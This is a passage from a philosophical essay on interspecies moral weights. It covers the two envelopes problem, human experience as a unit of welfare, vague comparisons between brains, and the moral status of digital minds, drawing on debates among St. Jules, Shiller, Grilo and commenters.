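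This also gives theories with very different foundations something in common. Neither global workspace theory nor integrated information theory provides a way to convert one's measure of experience into the other's, but both are meant to explain the same human experiences. St. Jules compares this to the discovery that ice is water. People learned that there was more water in the world than they had thought, but the liquid water they already knew about was unchanged. Similarly, discovering that chickens suffer would add to the suffering we know about without changing how bad human suffering is.

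In a later comment, St. Jules added an analogy with the gram, originally defined as the mass of a cubic centimetre of pure water at the temperature of melting ice. If its inventors had not specified purity or temperature, the unit would have been vague, but people could still have used it and made it more precise later. Human experience might similarly serve as a provisional unit.

A chicken's experience can't serve as our unit, because we understand it only by comparison with our own. St. Jules also points out that chickens might not matter at all, in which case using them as the unit would mean dividing by zero. This second reason is weaker, since he concedes in a footnote that humans, or any one kind of human welfare, could in principle have zero weight too. The case for the human unit therefore depends on our direct access to human experience.

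St. Jules rejected such comparisons until about December 2023, and originally intended some of the post's material for a piece arguing strongly against them. He credits the idea of treating the problem as uncertainty relative to our own experience to Adam Shriver and to Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities. Shiller later defended a similar view in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024).

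The argument covers only the welfare that people can access and report, so any conscious subsystems would count as additional moral patients. It also works less well when theories disagree about what is fundamentally valuable. For a total utilitarian, a happy life adds value even if the person would otherwise never have existed. On some person-affecting views, what matters is that things go better from someone's point of view, and merely possible people have no point of view. One view treats as fundamental what the other treats as only a measure or consequence of what matters, so the two may share no fact to hold fixed.

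### More than one human reference point

The two envelopes problem can also arise within a single person. Suppose a certain unpleasant experience matters either twice or half as much as a certain belief-like preference, with equal probability. If we hold the value of either one fixed, the other is worth 1.25 times as much on average. Comparing two pains can raise the same difficulty. St. Jules is unsure how their own worst pains compare with one another, and doubts there is a precise answer. Duties, rights and special relationships also give moral reasons whose strength relative to pain is uncertain.

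St. Jules therefore proposes using several reference points, each a particular experience or moral reason whose value we hold fixed while measuring everything else against it. For each reference point R, we estimate a human's moral weight, H_R, and a chicken's, C_R. We can combine the results in a weighted sum if we know roughly how the reference points compare. Otherwise, we need a method that requires no common unit, such as a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent each view in proportion to its probability and negotiate a decision.

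Karnofsky's figure of 0.005 can survive as a lower bound even though H_R is now uncertain. St. Jules assumes that neither weight is negative and that, for every value x:

P[C_R ≥ x/100] ≥ 0.5 × P[H_R ≥ x]

In words, the probability that a chicken matters at least a hundredth of any given amount is at least half the probability that a human matters at least that full amount. The expected value of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve showing its probability of reaching each level. The chicken's curve is at least as high as the human's would be if shrunk to half its height and a hundredth of its width, so E[C_R] ≥ 0.5 × 1/100 × E[H_R] = 0.005 × E[H_R]. St. Jules also assumes at least a 50% chance that C_R is positive, but that assumption isn't necessary for this derivation.

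The condition is hard to meet when human value might be very large. Suppose the reference point is a stubbed toe, and you give a 10% chance to the view that human dignity is worth a million stubbed toes. The bound then requires at least a 5% chance that a chicken matters as much as 10,000 stubbed toes. Someone who thinks that only rational beings have dignity, and that chickens otherwise matter little, could reasonably reject this.

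St. Jules argues that the main moral theories probably give chickens enough weight. Korsgaard and the philosopher Tom Regan extended Kantian protections to animals. Contractualism, which requires us to be able to justify our actions to those they affect, could allow a trustee to represent hens. Hens arguably already complain for themselves through their calls and attempts to escape. Farmers, and perhaps consumers, are also responsible for the birds' existence and may therefore owe them something.

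But this argument depends on comparisons between moral theories, which the human unit alone doesn't provide. If Regan and Korsgaard apply Kant's own reasons more widely, those reasons may be just as strong for hens. If they identified different reasons, those might be far weaker than Kant's or impossible to compare with them. St. Jules leaves this problem open.

Even with a sound unit, a small chance of enormous value can dominate an expected value calculation. When a commenter whom St. Jules elsewhere calls Owen raised this problem, St. Jules attributed it to maximising expected value and suggested dividing resources among several worldviews. One budget might centre on humans, another on mammals and birds, and another on all vertebrates. St. Jules added that, to be consistent, anyone who considers a 1% chance that chickens matter as much as humans too small to act on should also be unwilling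 to bet everything on a project for humans with a 1% chance of success.

### The alien objection

St. Jules discusses an odd consequence of using human units. Suppose humans and intelligent aliens agree that alien suffering could be half as bad or twice as bad as human suffering. Humans who hold the value of human suffering fixed will give aliens more weight than themselves, while aliens who hold the value of their own suffering fixed will give humans more weight. St. Jules finds this no worse than other disagreements about what matters, since each side has evidence about its own suffering that the other lacks.

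Owen objected that this behaviour predictably does less good, and gave an example about charities. Two people agree that there is a 50% chance that bednets do twice as much good as deworming pills, and a 50% chance of the reverse. One studies bednets and the other studies deworming, and each becomes 10% more effective in their own field. Each now has a firm idea of how much good their own option does, and estimates that the other does 1.25 times as much. Switching therefore seems to offer a 25% gain, compared with 10% for staying, so both switch. If one option is really worth 1 unit and the other 2, the pair would do 3.3 units of good by staying and only 3 by switching, whichever option is better.

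St. Jules accepted this consequence and said the two could avoid the loss by trading. Owen then asked about a single person with nobody to trade with, who flips a coin to decide which option to study. That person would want to commit in advance to staying. St. Jules was reluctant to endorse the commitment, because the person would regret it whichever way the coin landed. But he conceded that knowing the other study would have produced evidence against switching is itself evidence against switching, perhaps strong evidence. The same concession applies to humans, who know that the aliens' experience would count against favouring aliens.

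St. Jules found one version of the case without a conflict. In it, someone remembers stubbing a toe but can't tell whether they are a human or an alien. The remembered pain is the same either way, so they can use it as a single unit. They think they are equally likely to be either species, and they value their own species at 1 and estimate the other at 1.25. Humans and aliens then both average 1.125, so the person favours neither.

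In the comments on Shiller's post, Lukas Finnveden restated the objection using a person who has forgotten what any experience is like. At first this person has no reason to favour either species, so they would accept a penny to help humans. Once they experience human life and adopt the human unit, they pay two pennies to switch to helping aliens, and are certain to lose a penny overall. St. Jules replied that people are never in this position because they learn what welfare is from their own experience. This explains why nobody will lose the penny, but it doesn't show that the estimate made after experiencing human life is better than the one made before.

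Another commenter, titotal, gave an example in which both species have the same values because moral worth depends only on neuron count. A human crew and an alien crew each have a member stranded in space, and there is time to save only one. The humans think there is a 25% chance that the alien has a tenth as many neurons as a human, a 50% chance that it has the same number and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. The alien's expected neuron count is therefore 3.025 times the human's, so the humans save the alien even if the human is slightly closer. The aliens reason the same way and save the human. St. Jules replied that the two species have slightly different concepts of what they value, but this doesn't resolve the problem when both are counting neurons.

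Shiller's reply, which Owen had also suggested, uses the standard solution to the puzzle about money, which is that the odds that the other envelope holds more must depend on what you find in your own. If you had a reasonable prior estimate of how many neurons intelligent beings have, and humans turned out to have an unusually large number, you should expect the alien to have fewer. Finnveden answered that nobody had done this for suffering. It would mean estimating how bad experiences are before having any, then checking whether your own turned out better or worse than expected. St. Jules also doubts that anyone could choose such a starting estimate without being arbitrary. It is therefore unclear how to apply the standard solution to pain, although it works for neurons.

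St. Jules distinguishes chickens from aliens because chickens hold no competing moral theory. titotal thought that a method giving the wrong answer for aliens was probably wrong for chickens too. Without a competing theory, the disagreement disappears, but someone who thinks the aliens' estimate and ours are equally biased will still suspect ours when we apply it to chickens.

### How much welfare each theory gives humans

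Another commenter had once accepted the human unit for St. Jules's reasons but came to think that direct experience can't fix the scale. They imagined a robot without feelings that works out the correct theory of welfare by interviewing people. The robot could learn that breaking an arm is ten times as bad as stubbing a toe, but it wouldn't be surprised if God told it that a stubbed toe was worth −1 unit, or a thousandth of that. The commenter argued that all theories of welfare predict only ratios and are compatible with any absolute amount. On this view, feeling a pain can't show that human welfare is the same size on two theories, so we need to estimate how it compares between them.

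The commenter's example has two theories. Theory 1 has a 90% probability and makes a chicken's welfare one ten-billionth of a human's. Theory 2 has a 10% probability and makes it one hundredth. Let H₁ and H₂ be human welfare on the two theories. The ratio we want is then:

E[C]/E[H] = (0.9 × H₁ × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × H₂ × 0.01) / (0.9 × H₁ + 0.1 × H₂)

If H₁ and H₂ are equal, this comes to about 0.001. Simply averaging the inverse ratios makes a human worth about 9 billion chickens. But if human welfare is equal on the two theories, a chicken's welfare must be 100 million times as great on theory 2 as on theory 1. Including that factor makes a human worth about 1,000 chickens, which agrees with the first result, so the paradox disappears once we state how H₁ compares with H₂.

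The commenter thought it reasonable to treat H₁ and H₂ as equal here, because the theories disagree only about chickens. But other theories may disagree about humans. For example, one theory might make welfare proportional to neuron count, and another to its square. If the two agree about a brain of a million neurons, the second gives a human 86,000 times as much welfare as the first. With a 50% credence in each, a chicken is worth about 1/780 of a human if human welfare is held fixed across theories, but about 1/152,000 if the welfare of the million-neuron brain is held fixed instead.

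St. Jules replied that, unlike the robot, we know how bad a stubbed toe is. Neuron-count theories are attempts to explain that fact, so we should hold it fixed across them. Similarly, physicists could still compare the strength of gravity under Newton's and Einstein's theories, because both explained the same observations. St. Jules conceded that our experiences don't determine a unique scale and that they may tell us little about how hedonistic theories compare with others. The commenter did not concede and was still working on the mathematics.

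St. Jules has the stronger case when the theories are attempts to explain human pain. The squared theory then implies that a brain of a million neurons feels very little, not that humans feel more than they thought. The objection is stronger if we have an independent reason to think that the theories give the same result for small brains.

Our knowledge of human experience is also less secure than the argument implies. One commenter pointed out that we may forget how bad severe pain was, and that some people may feel things more intensely than others. Averaging over those possibilities would lead each person to give other people's experiences more weight than their own. St. Jules largely agreed and recommended using several reference points.

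### Whether the problem affects the Moral Weight Project

The Moral Weight Project averaged its models' results with human welfare as the unit, so choosing the wrong unit could distort its estimates. Vasco Grilo showed how much the choice can matter with an example in comments on both posts. One model in twelve makes a human worth 389 chickens, the ratio of their neuron counts, and the rest make a human worth about 3. A chicken is then worth 0.305 of a human if the results are averaged in human units, but only 0.028 if they are averaged in chicken units. Grilo suggested using a geometric mean, which gives about 0.22 in both. St. Jules objected that this doesn't maximise expected value and doesn't work if a chicken might have no welfare at all. Shiller added that the ratios alone aren't enough to determine the right average.

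Shiller explained this with an example in which an oracle tells you that one charity does ten times as much good as another, when you had thought it did five times as much. You could raise your estimate of the first charity or lower your estimate of the second, and the choice affects any average you take later. The Moral Weight Project avoids this ambiguity by always adjusting its estimate for the animal. Every model assigns 0 to not existing as a subject of welfare and 1 to the human welfare range. Two shared points are enough to align the models' scales, just as two known temperatures are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

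The project assumes hedonism throughout, so its models differ in which traits, such as brain size or avoidance behaviour, they treat as good evidence of how intensely an animal feels, but not in whether feelings matter. Shiller acknowledged one exception, a set of proxies based on a distinction between higher and lower pleasures, but said that removing it would not significantly change the results.

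This defence assumes we can learn more through introspection than St. Jules's particular reference points require. You can learn how bad a pricked finger feels by pricking one, but few people have experienced anything near the worst pain a human can feel. Shiller says that the project assumes some direct access to this whole range, and considers the assumption acceptable because it is widely shared.

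Shiller also thinks that some moral theories are similar enough to compare. Suppose one theory values only pleasure and pain, and another values them for the same reasons but also values autonomy. We can then assume that a pain is equally bad on both theories and measure autonomy against it. Nick Laing asked how this would affect the example in *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, where global health scored 500.5 units and animal welfare 250.5. There, animals get 500 units if hedonism is true but almost none if it is false. Shiller replaced the non-hedonistic theory with one that values pain as much as hedonism does but also values human flourishing. The animals then get 500 units on both theories, and global health wins by only half a unit.

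Tomasik and the researcher Carl Shulman raised a more basic objection, suggesting that which states count as suffering is partly a moral question. If so, we might know everything about an animal's brain and still not know whether it suffers, and holding human pain fixed wouldn't settle that. Shiller found this more plausible for insects than for chickens, because insects are less likely to share the kind of state that underlies human consciousness. One response would be to treat welfare ranges themselves as indeterminate, but the project was designed to produce precise numbers.

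## Vague comparisons, degrees of capacity and digital minds

St. Jules thinks that many questions about how one being's welfare compares with another's have no precise answer. Some philosophers hold that any two individuals' welfare must be comparable, and consider gaps in comparability a flaw in a theory. Others, such as Daniel Hausman (1995) writing about preferences, have argued that such comparisons are impossible. In *Welfare and moral weights*, St. Jules takes the middle position that comparisons can be vague and get vaguer the more two beings differ.

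### From one brain to another

Pains are easiest to compare across two brains that work in exactly the same way. If we can compare two pains within one brain, we can also compare pains across these two. We find the state in the second brain that corresponds to the first brain's pain, then compare that state with the second brain's own pain.

Suppose we remove a few of the neurons that contribute to unpleasantness in the second brain, or make them less sensitive, and send both brains the same pain signals. The second brain's pain is probably no worse than the first's and may be slightly milder. We may also be able to find a weaker pain in the first brain that is clearly no worse than the second brain's pain, which would limit how much milder the second brain's pain could be. Perhaps the alteration lowers unpleasantness by between 0 and 0.01 units. There may be no fact about the exact amount,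 but the bounds are tight enough for a fairly precise comparison.

To compare very different brains, St. Jules imagines a chain of such changes through hypothetical intermediate brains and adds up the bounds. If one change adds between 1 and 4 units of unpleasantness and the next removes between 1 and 3, the net change is between −2 (1 − 3) and +3 (4 − 1), so we can no longer tell whether the first brain or the third has the worse pain. Making both changes again gives a range of −4 to +6, and a fifth change of +2 to +3 gives −2 to +9. The range has grown from 3 units wide after the first change to 11 after the fifth.

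We can still learn the direction of the total change from a long chain, even if we can't learn its size. For example, if a thousand changes each lower unpleasantness by between 0 and 0.01 units, the total change is between −10 and 0. But a chicken's brain differs from a human's in more than the number of neurons, and a chain between them would probably include changes with opposite effects.

Adding bounds can also exaggerate the vagueness. St. Jules gives the example of a change that adds 1 to 3 units, followed by its reversal. The bounds add up to −2 to +2, although the brain is back where it started and the true total is 0. There may also be many chains between the same two brains. If the bounds from each chain are sound, the answer must fall within all of them, so a well-chosen chain could narrow the range. St. Jules's argument therefore gives a reason to expect wide bounds between humans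 and chickens, but doesn't show how wide they are.

### Wide uncertainty or no fact of the matter

One commenter agreed that comparisons become more uncertain as beings differ more, but saw no point at which they go from extremely difficult to impossible. The commenter estimated that their own welfare at that moment was 0.5 to 1.5 times that of a random human who is awake, and that a random nematode's was 10⁻¹⁷ to 1 times that human's. The nematode's lower bound is roughly the square of the ratio of a nematode's neurons to a human's. On this view, the range reflects our ignorance, and we can still average over it.

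St. Jules replied that the nematode's case could be worse than that. There may be standards for sentience that nematodes don't meet, and we might be able to give those standards only a range of probabilities that goes up to 100%, not a precise one. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0 to 1. Whenever an action affects nematodes more than humans relative to their welfare ranges, allowing for how many are affected and for how long, it would be indeterminate which it affects more in absolute terms. St. Jules thinks this would be true every time in practice.

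An invented case shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose a change in land use affects a million nematodes by a tenth of their welfare range, and one person by half of theirs, for the same length of time. If the ratio of a nematode's welfare range to a person's is 1, the effect on the nematodes is 200,000 times as large as the effect on the person. If it is 0, the nematodes don't count at all. Someone who treats every power of ten between 10⁻¹⁷ and 1 as equally likely gets an average ratio of about 0.026, which makes the effect on the nematodes about 5,000 times as large. But at the median, about 3 × 10⁻⁹, the effect on the person is more than 1,000 times as large. Almost all the average comes from the top few powers of ten, so a precise answer depends heavily on a choice of distribution that is hard to justify.

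Vasco Grilo and St. Jules had a related argument about how to weight different models of welfare. Fischer's book gives 30% to a neurophysiological model, 10% to a model that treats species as equal and 60% to a simple additive model. Grilo objected that people who can't justify such weights rarely give any model much less than an equal share, which can cause huge mistakes. In his example, seven-year-olds are asked whether gravity varies with distance to the power of −2, −20 or −200. If 60% choose the correct answer, −2, and the rest divide equally between the other two, the average is −45.2. Grilo thought the right conclusion would be that the children have no idea.

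Grilo still wanted precise expected values, and proposed using probability distributions instead of the fixed weights in the book and in Rethink Priorities' digital consciousness model. St. Jules asked how anyone could choose those distributions without being arbitrary, but admitted that imprecise probabilities raise a similar problem, because someone has to decide which probabilities to include. St. Jules thinks some arbitrary choices are unavoidable, and that we can stop refining them when they no longer affect a decision.

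Grilo suspected that the dispute matters little in practice, since reducing such large uncertainty is probably better than acting on the current best guess. That is good advice if there is something to discover, but if the comparison is vague because nobody has settled what sentience means, studying nematodes more closely may not narrow the range.

### Welfare as a list of values

According to attention schema theory, our belief that we are conscious comes from the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Tomasik has suggested that Windows Task Manager, which shows what a computer is working on, may be a similar model of the computer's "attention", which would make it conscious to some degree. St. Jules thinks this comparison is loose and at best "only sort of true". Other animals fall between Task Manager and humans. They have far more sophisticated versions of its capacities and others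 that it lacks entirely, but most apparently don't think about their own thoughts or have a story about who they are.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who developed the theory, might reject the example. He says an attention schema leads a system to believe it is conscious, not that it makes the system conscious. But when Wilterson and Graziano (2021) asked whether a very simple artificial agent with a model of its own attention was conscious, they answered "Yes and no." The agent had a simple version of some of the information that may lead humans to believe they have experiences.

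The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a similar view of animals. Asked whether bees are conscious, he hesitated and then said yes. He said the question was how minimal their consciousness is and whether it deserves the name, not how confident he was. If he was right, giving bees a 30% chance of being conscious misdescribes the problem, because we could know everything about a bee and still have to decide whether to call it conscious.

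St. Jules therefore proposes representing a being's welfare, or its welfare range, as a list of values:

(w₁, w₂, w₃, …)

Each value belongs to one standard, which is a precise definition of a kind of welfare and a method for calculating it. For example, w₁ might measure how well someone's life is going by their own judgement, and count only beings that can decide how to judge their lives. w₂ could use the same method with a slightly stricter definition of deciding. Another value might measure felt desires by motivational salience and require an attention schema of a certain sophistication. A being that doesn't meet a standard gets a zero for it. Humans probably have fewer zeros than other animals, because they have more kinds of self-awareness. A standard can also include a rule for counting how many times one brain meets it, which allows for the possibility of conscious subsystems.

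We can compare two beings on one standard at a time, or combine the values into a weighted sum:

W = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each coefficient is the probability that we should apply the standard, multiplied by the standard's weight if we do. The probabilities can add up to more than 100%, since several standards may matter at once. Formal arguments, including some from expected utility theory, support using a sum of this kind, but they don't determine the weights.

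St. Jules shows how much the missing weights matter with a case in which we give an 80% probability to standard 1 and 20% to standard 2. Chickens have the same welfare range as humans on standard 1 but don't meet standard 2. A chicken's expected moral weight relative to a human's depends on how much standard 2 matters if it applies, so it isn't necessarily 80%. In the illustrative numbers that follow, the weight of standard 1 and the human welfare range on both standards are set to 1.

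| Weight of standard 2 | Human total | Chicken total | Chicken as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.80002 | 0.8 | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000.8 | 0.8 | 0.0004% |

The last row changes a great deal if chickens have even a 1% chance of meeting standard 2. The chicken's total is then 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 2,000.8, or about 1% of the human's. St. Jules concludes that we can set a meaningful lower bound on a chicken's expected weight unless we are extremely confident that chickens fail some very important standard. If chickens had an 80% chance of meeting each standard, their expected weight would be 80% of a human's, however the standards were weighted. St. Jules finds a uniform 80% chance implausible because chickens almost certainly meet some standards and almost certainly fail others.

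The floor is less secure than it looks, because we can be extremely confident about some precise standards. For example, no chicken has 80 billion neurons. Weights based on neuron counts fit into the model as a long series of standards like this one. If f(N) is the moral weight of a brain with N neurons, and f(0) = 0, then:

f(N) = [f(1) − f(0)] + [f(2) − f(1)] + … + [f(N) − f(N − 1)]

Each bracket is the weight given to the standard of having at least that many neurons, and everything cancels except f(N). If every neuron adds the same amount, the ratio of a chicken's weight to a human's is about 1 to 390. Someone who accepts these standards can't raise the chicken's weight by appealing to a 1% chance that it has more neurons.

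St. Jules gives little weight to neuron numbers, but in a weighted sum even a little weight favours larger brains, unless other standards favour smaller ones.

But St. Jules doubts that the weights have any good justification. Measuring everything in human units doesn't determine them, because human experience provides several reference points with no common scale. St. Jules therefore prefers methods that don't need these weights, such as the moral parliament or variance voting, which rescales competing theories so that their valuations vary by the same amount. These methods still depend on the probability we assign to each theory, which can also be arbitrary, but a tiny probability of enormous value is less likely to dominate the result.

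### Standards that humans might not meet

The list can also contain zeros for humans where other beings have positive values. A comment from David Mathers prompted St. Jules to ask whether any standard that humans don't meet deserves weight.

One reason to think not is that we define suffering by reference to humans. We may be unsure what the definition requires, and so whether an insect or Task Manager meets it, but humans will meet it however we revise it. Extra neurons or functions wouldn't make it any truer that we can suffer, just as nothing could be more truly water than H₂O is.

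However, a more sophisticated alien or AI might have its own concept, which St. Jules calls a-suffering, and might attach moral value to it. It could find it vague whether humans a-suffer at all, much as we find it vague whether insects suffer. St. Jules suspects that a-suffering would have to involve different functions, not just more neurons doing what ours already do.

The AI might also be wrong to think that we lack anything important. It may find our case vague only because it has no access to our mental states. If it could feel human suffering as well as its own, it could compare the two directly, as a person compares a headache with grief, and might conclude that humans meet every standard that matters. St. Jules considers this reasonably likely but isn't confident enough to rely on it. St. Jules recommends giving at least a non-negligible probability, such as 1%, to there being important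 standards that other beings can meet and humans don't, and adds that 1% could be too low.

This is a probability, not a share of moral weight, and the two can differ enormously. Suppose we give 99% probability to a standard that humans and an AI meet equally, with a weight of 1, and 1% to a standard that only the AI meets, with a weight of a million. The AI's total is then about 10,001 and the human's is 0.99, so a human counts for about a ten-thousandth as much. These numbers are invented, and St. Jules's objections to arbitrary weights apply to them too. But anyone who uses a weighted sum to rank humans far above chickens has to accept that the same method could rank an AI far above humans.

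An AI could also outweigh a human without meeting any new standard. It might have a larger welfare range, or meet the same standards more times, either at once or over a longer life.

Researchers might find evidence about how much particular capacities matter by studying people who have lost a relevant function through brain damage, or temporarily through drugs or magnetic stimulation, and asking what the loss does to their experience. But the loss may affect people's ability to report an experience as well as the experience itself. St. Jules imagines that aliens or AIs could run similar tests on themselves without this problem, for the standards that only they meet.

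### Digital minds

An exact digital copy of a human mind should be easy to compare with the original. St. Jules says the argument from identical brains seems directly useful only for artificial duplicates like this. That argument relies on functionalism, so it applies only if a copy that works the same way also has the same experiences. One can infer from St. Jules's general argument that an AI built very differently from a brain would be much harder to compare with a human, because the chain of changes from a human brain to such a system would have to be long and its bounds could be very wide.

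Other artificial minds might have only some human kinds of welfare. Philosophers have imagined "Vulcans", named after the species in *Star Trek*, who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain. St. Jules thinks such beings would matter morally and could still believe that things matter, for instance because principles they accept imply it. Some unusual humans or future AIs could be like this. An AI that pursued goals with neither feelings nor beliefs about value would presumably have little or no moral importance, like the conscious planner who believes that nothing matters.

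On some panpsychist views, and some views that treat consciousness as a matter of degree, having beliefs about value might be enough for minimal consciousness. Very simple programs could then come into consideration, though that wouldn't determine how much weight to give them.

In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules extends the case for human units to artificial systems and rejects using an artificial system as the unit. An intelligent AI with its own experiences might reasonably start from those instead, and would then disagree with humans about priorities, as the aliens would. St. Jules considers whether each side should give some weight to the other's perspective. That could bring them closer to agreement, but they would need a way to combine perspectives without a common scale, and each would have to decide whether the other has a perspective at all. St.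 Jules is also reluctant to give up moral views such as impartiality just because others reject them.

Uncertainty about the nature of consciousness creates a further difficulty. Illusionists accept that consciousness exists but deny that it has the private, indescribable qualities it seems to have. The philosopher François Kammerer (2019) argued that, if those qualities would be what makes pain bad, it would be an amazing coincidence for pain to be exactly as bad without them. St. Jules replies that we can hold the badness of human pain fixed and accept that we may have been wrong about its source. As St. Jules acknowledges, this is less convincing than the same argument about chickens, because someone who values those qualities for their own sake values something different from someone who values the processes behind the appearance. A machine that reproduced every process behind human pain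 might suffer as we do if the special qualities don't exist, but might have nothing that matters morally if they do exist and only they matter.

Fischer and colleagues suggest in their joint paper that digital minds could also have conscious subsystems, possibly more per individual than humans have. They cite Shulman's view that tiny programs we could write today might meet the minimum requirements of existing theories of consciousness. If most of the value in the long-term future is in digital minds, these additional subjects would give people who already prioritise that future an even stronger reason to do so. The co-authors doubt that this would persuade anyone else, because adding several orders of magnitude more subjects doesn't address the concerns of people who think we can't predict our effects on the distant future or have almost no chance of changing it.

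One of the co-authors' reasons for doubting that brains contain conscious subsystems applies less well to machines. Evolution is unlikely to have put a complete fly-like mind inside a human brain, but engineers could build a digital mind from programs that previously worked as independent agents. Their doubts about applying theories of consciousness beyond human reports are at least as relevant to machines as to brains. Finding the right kind of processing in a program's components wouldn't by itself show that they are conscious.
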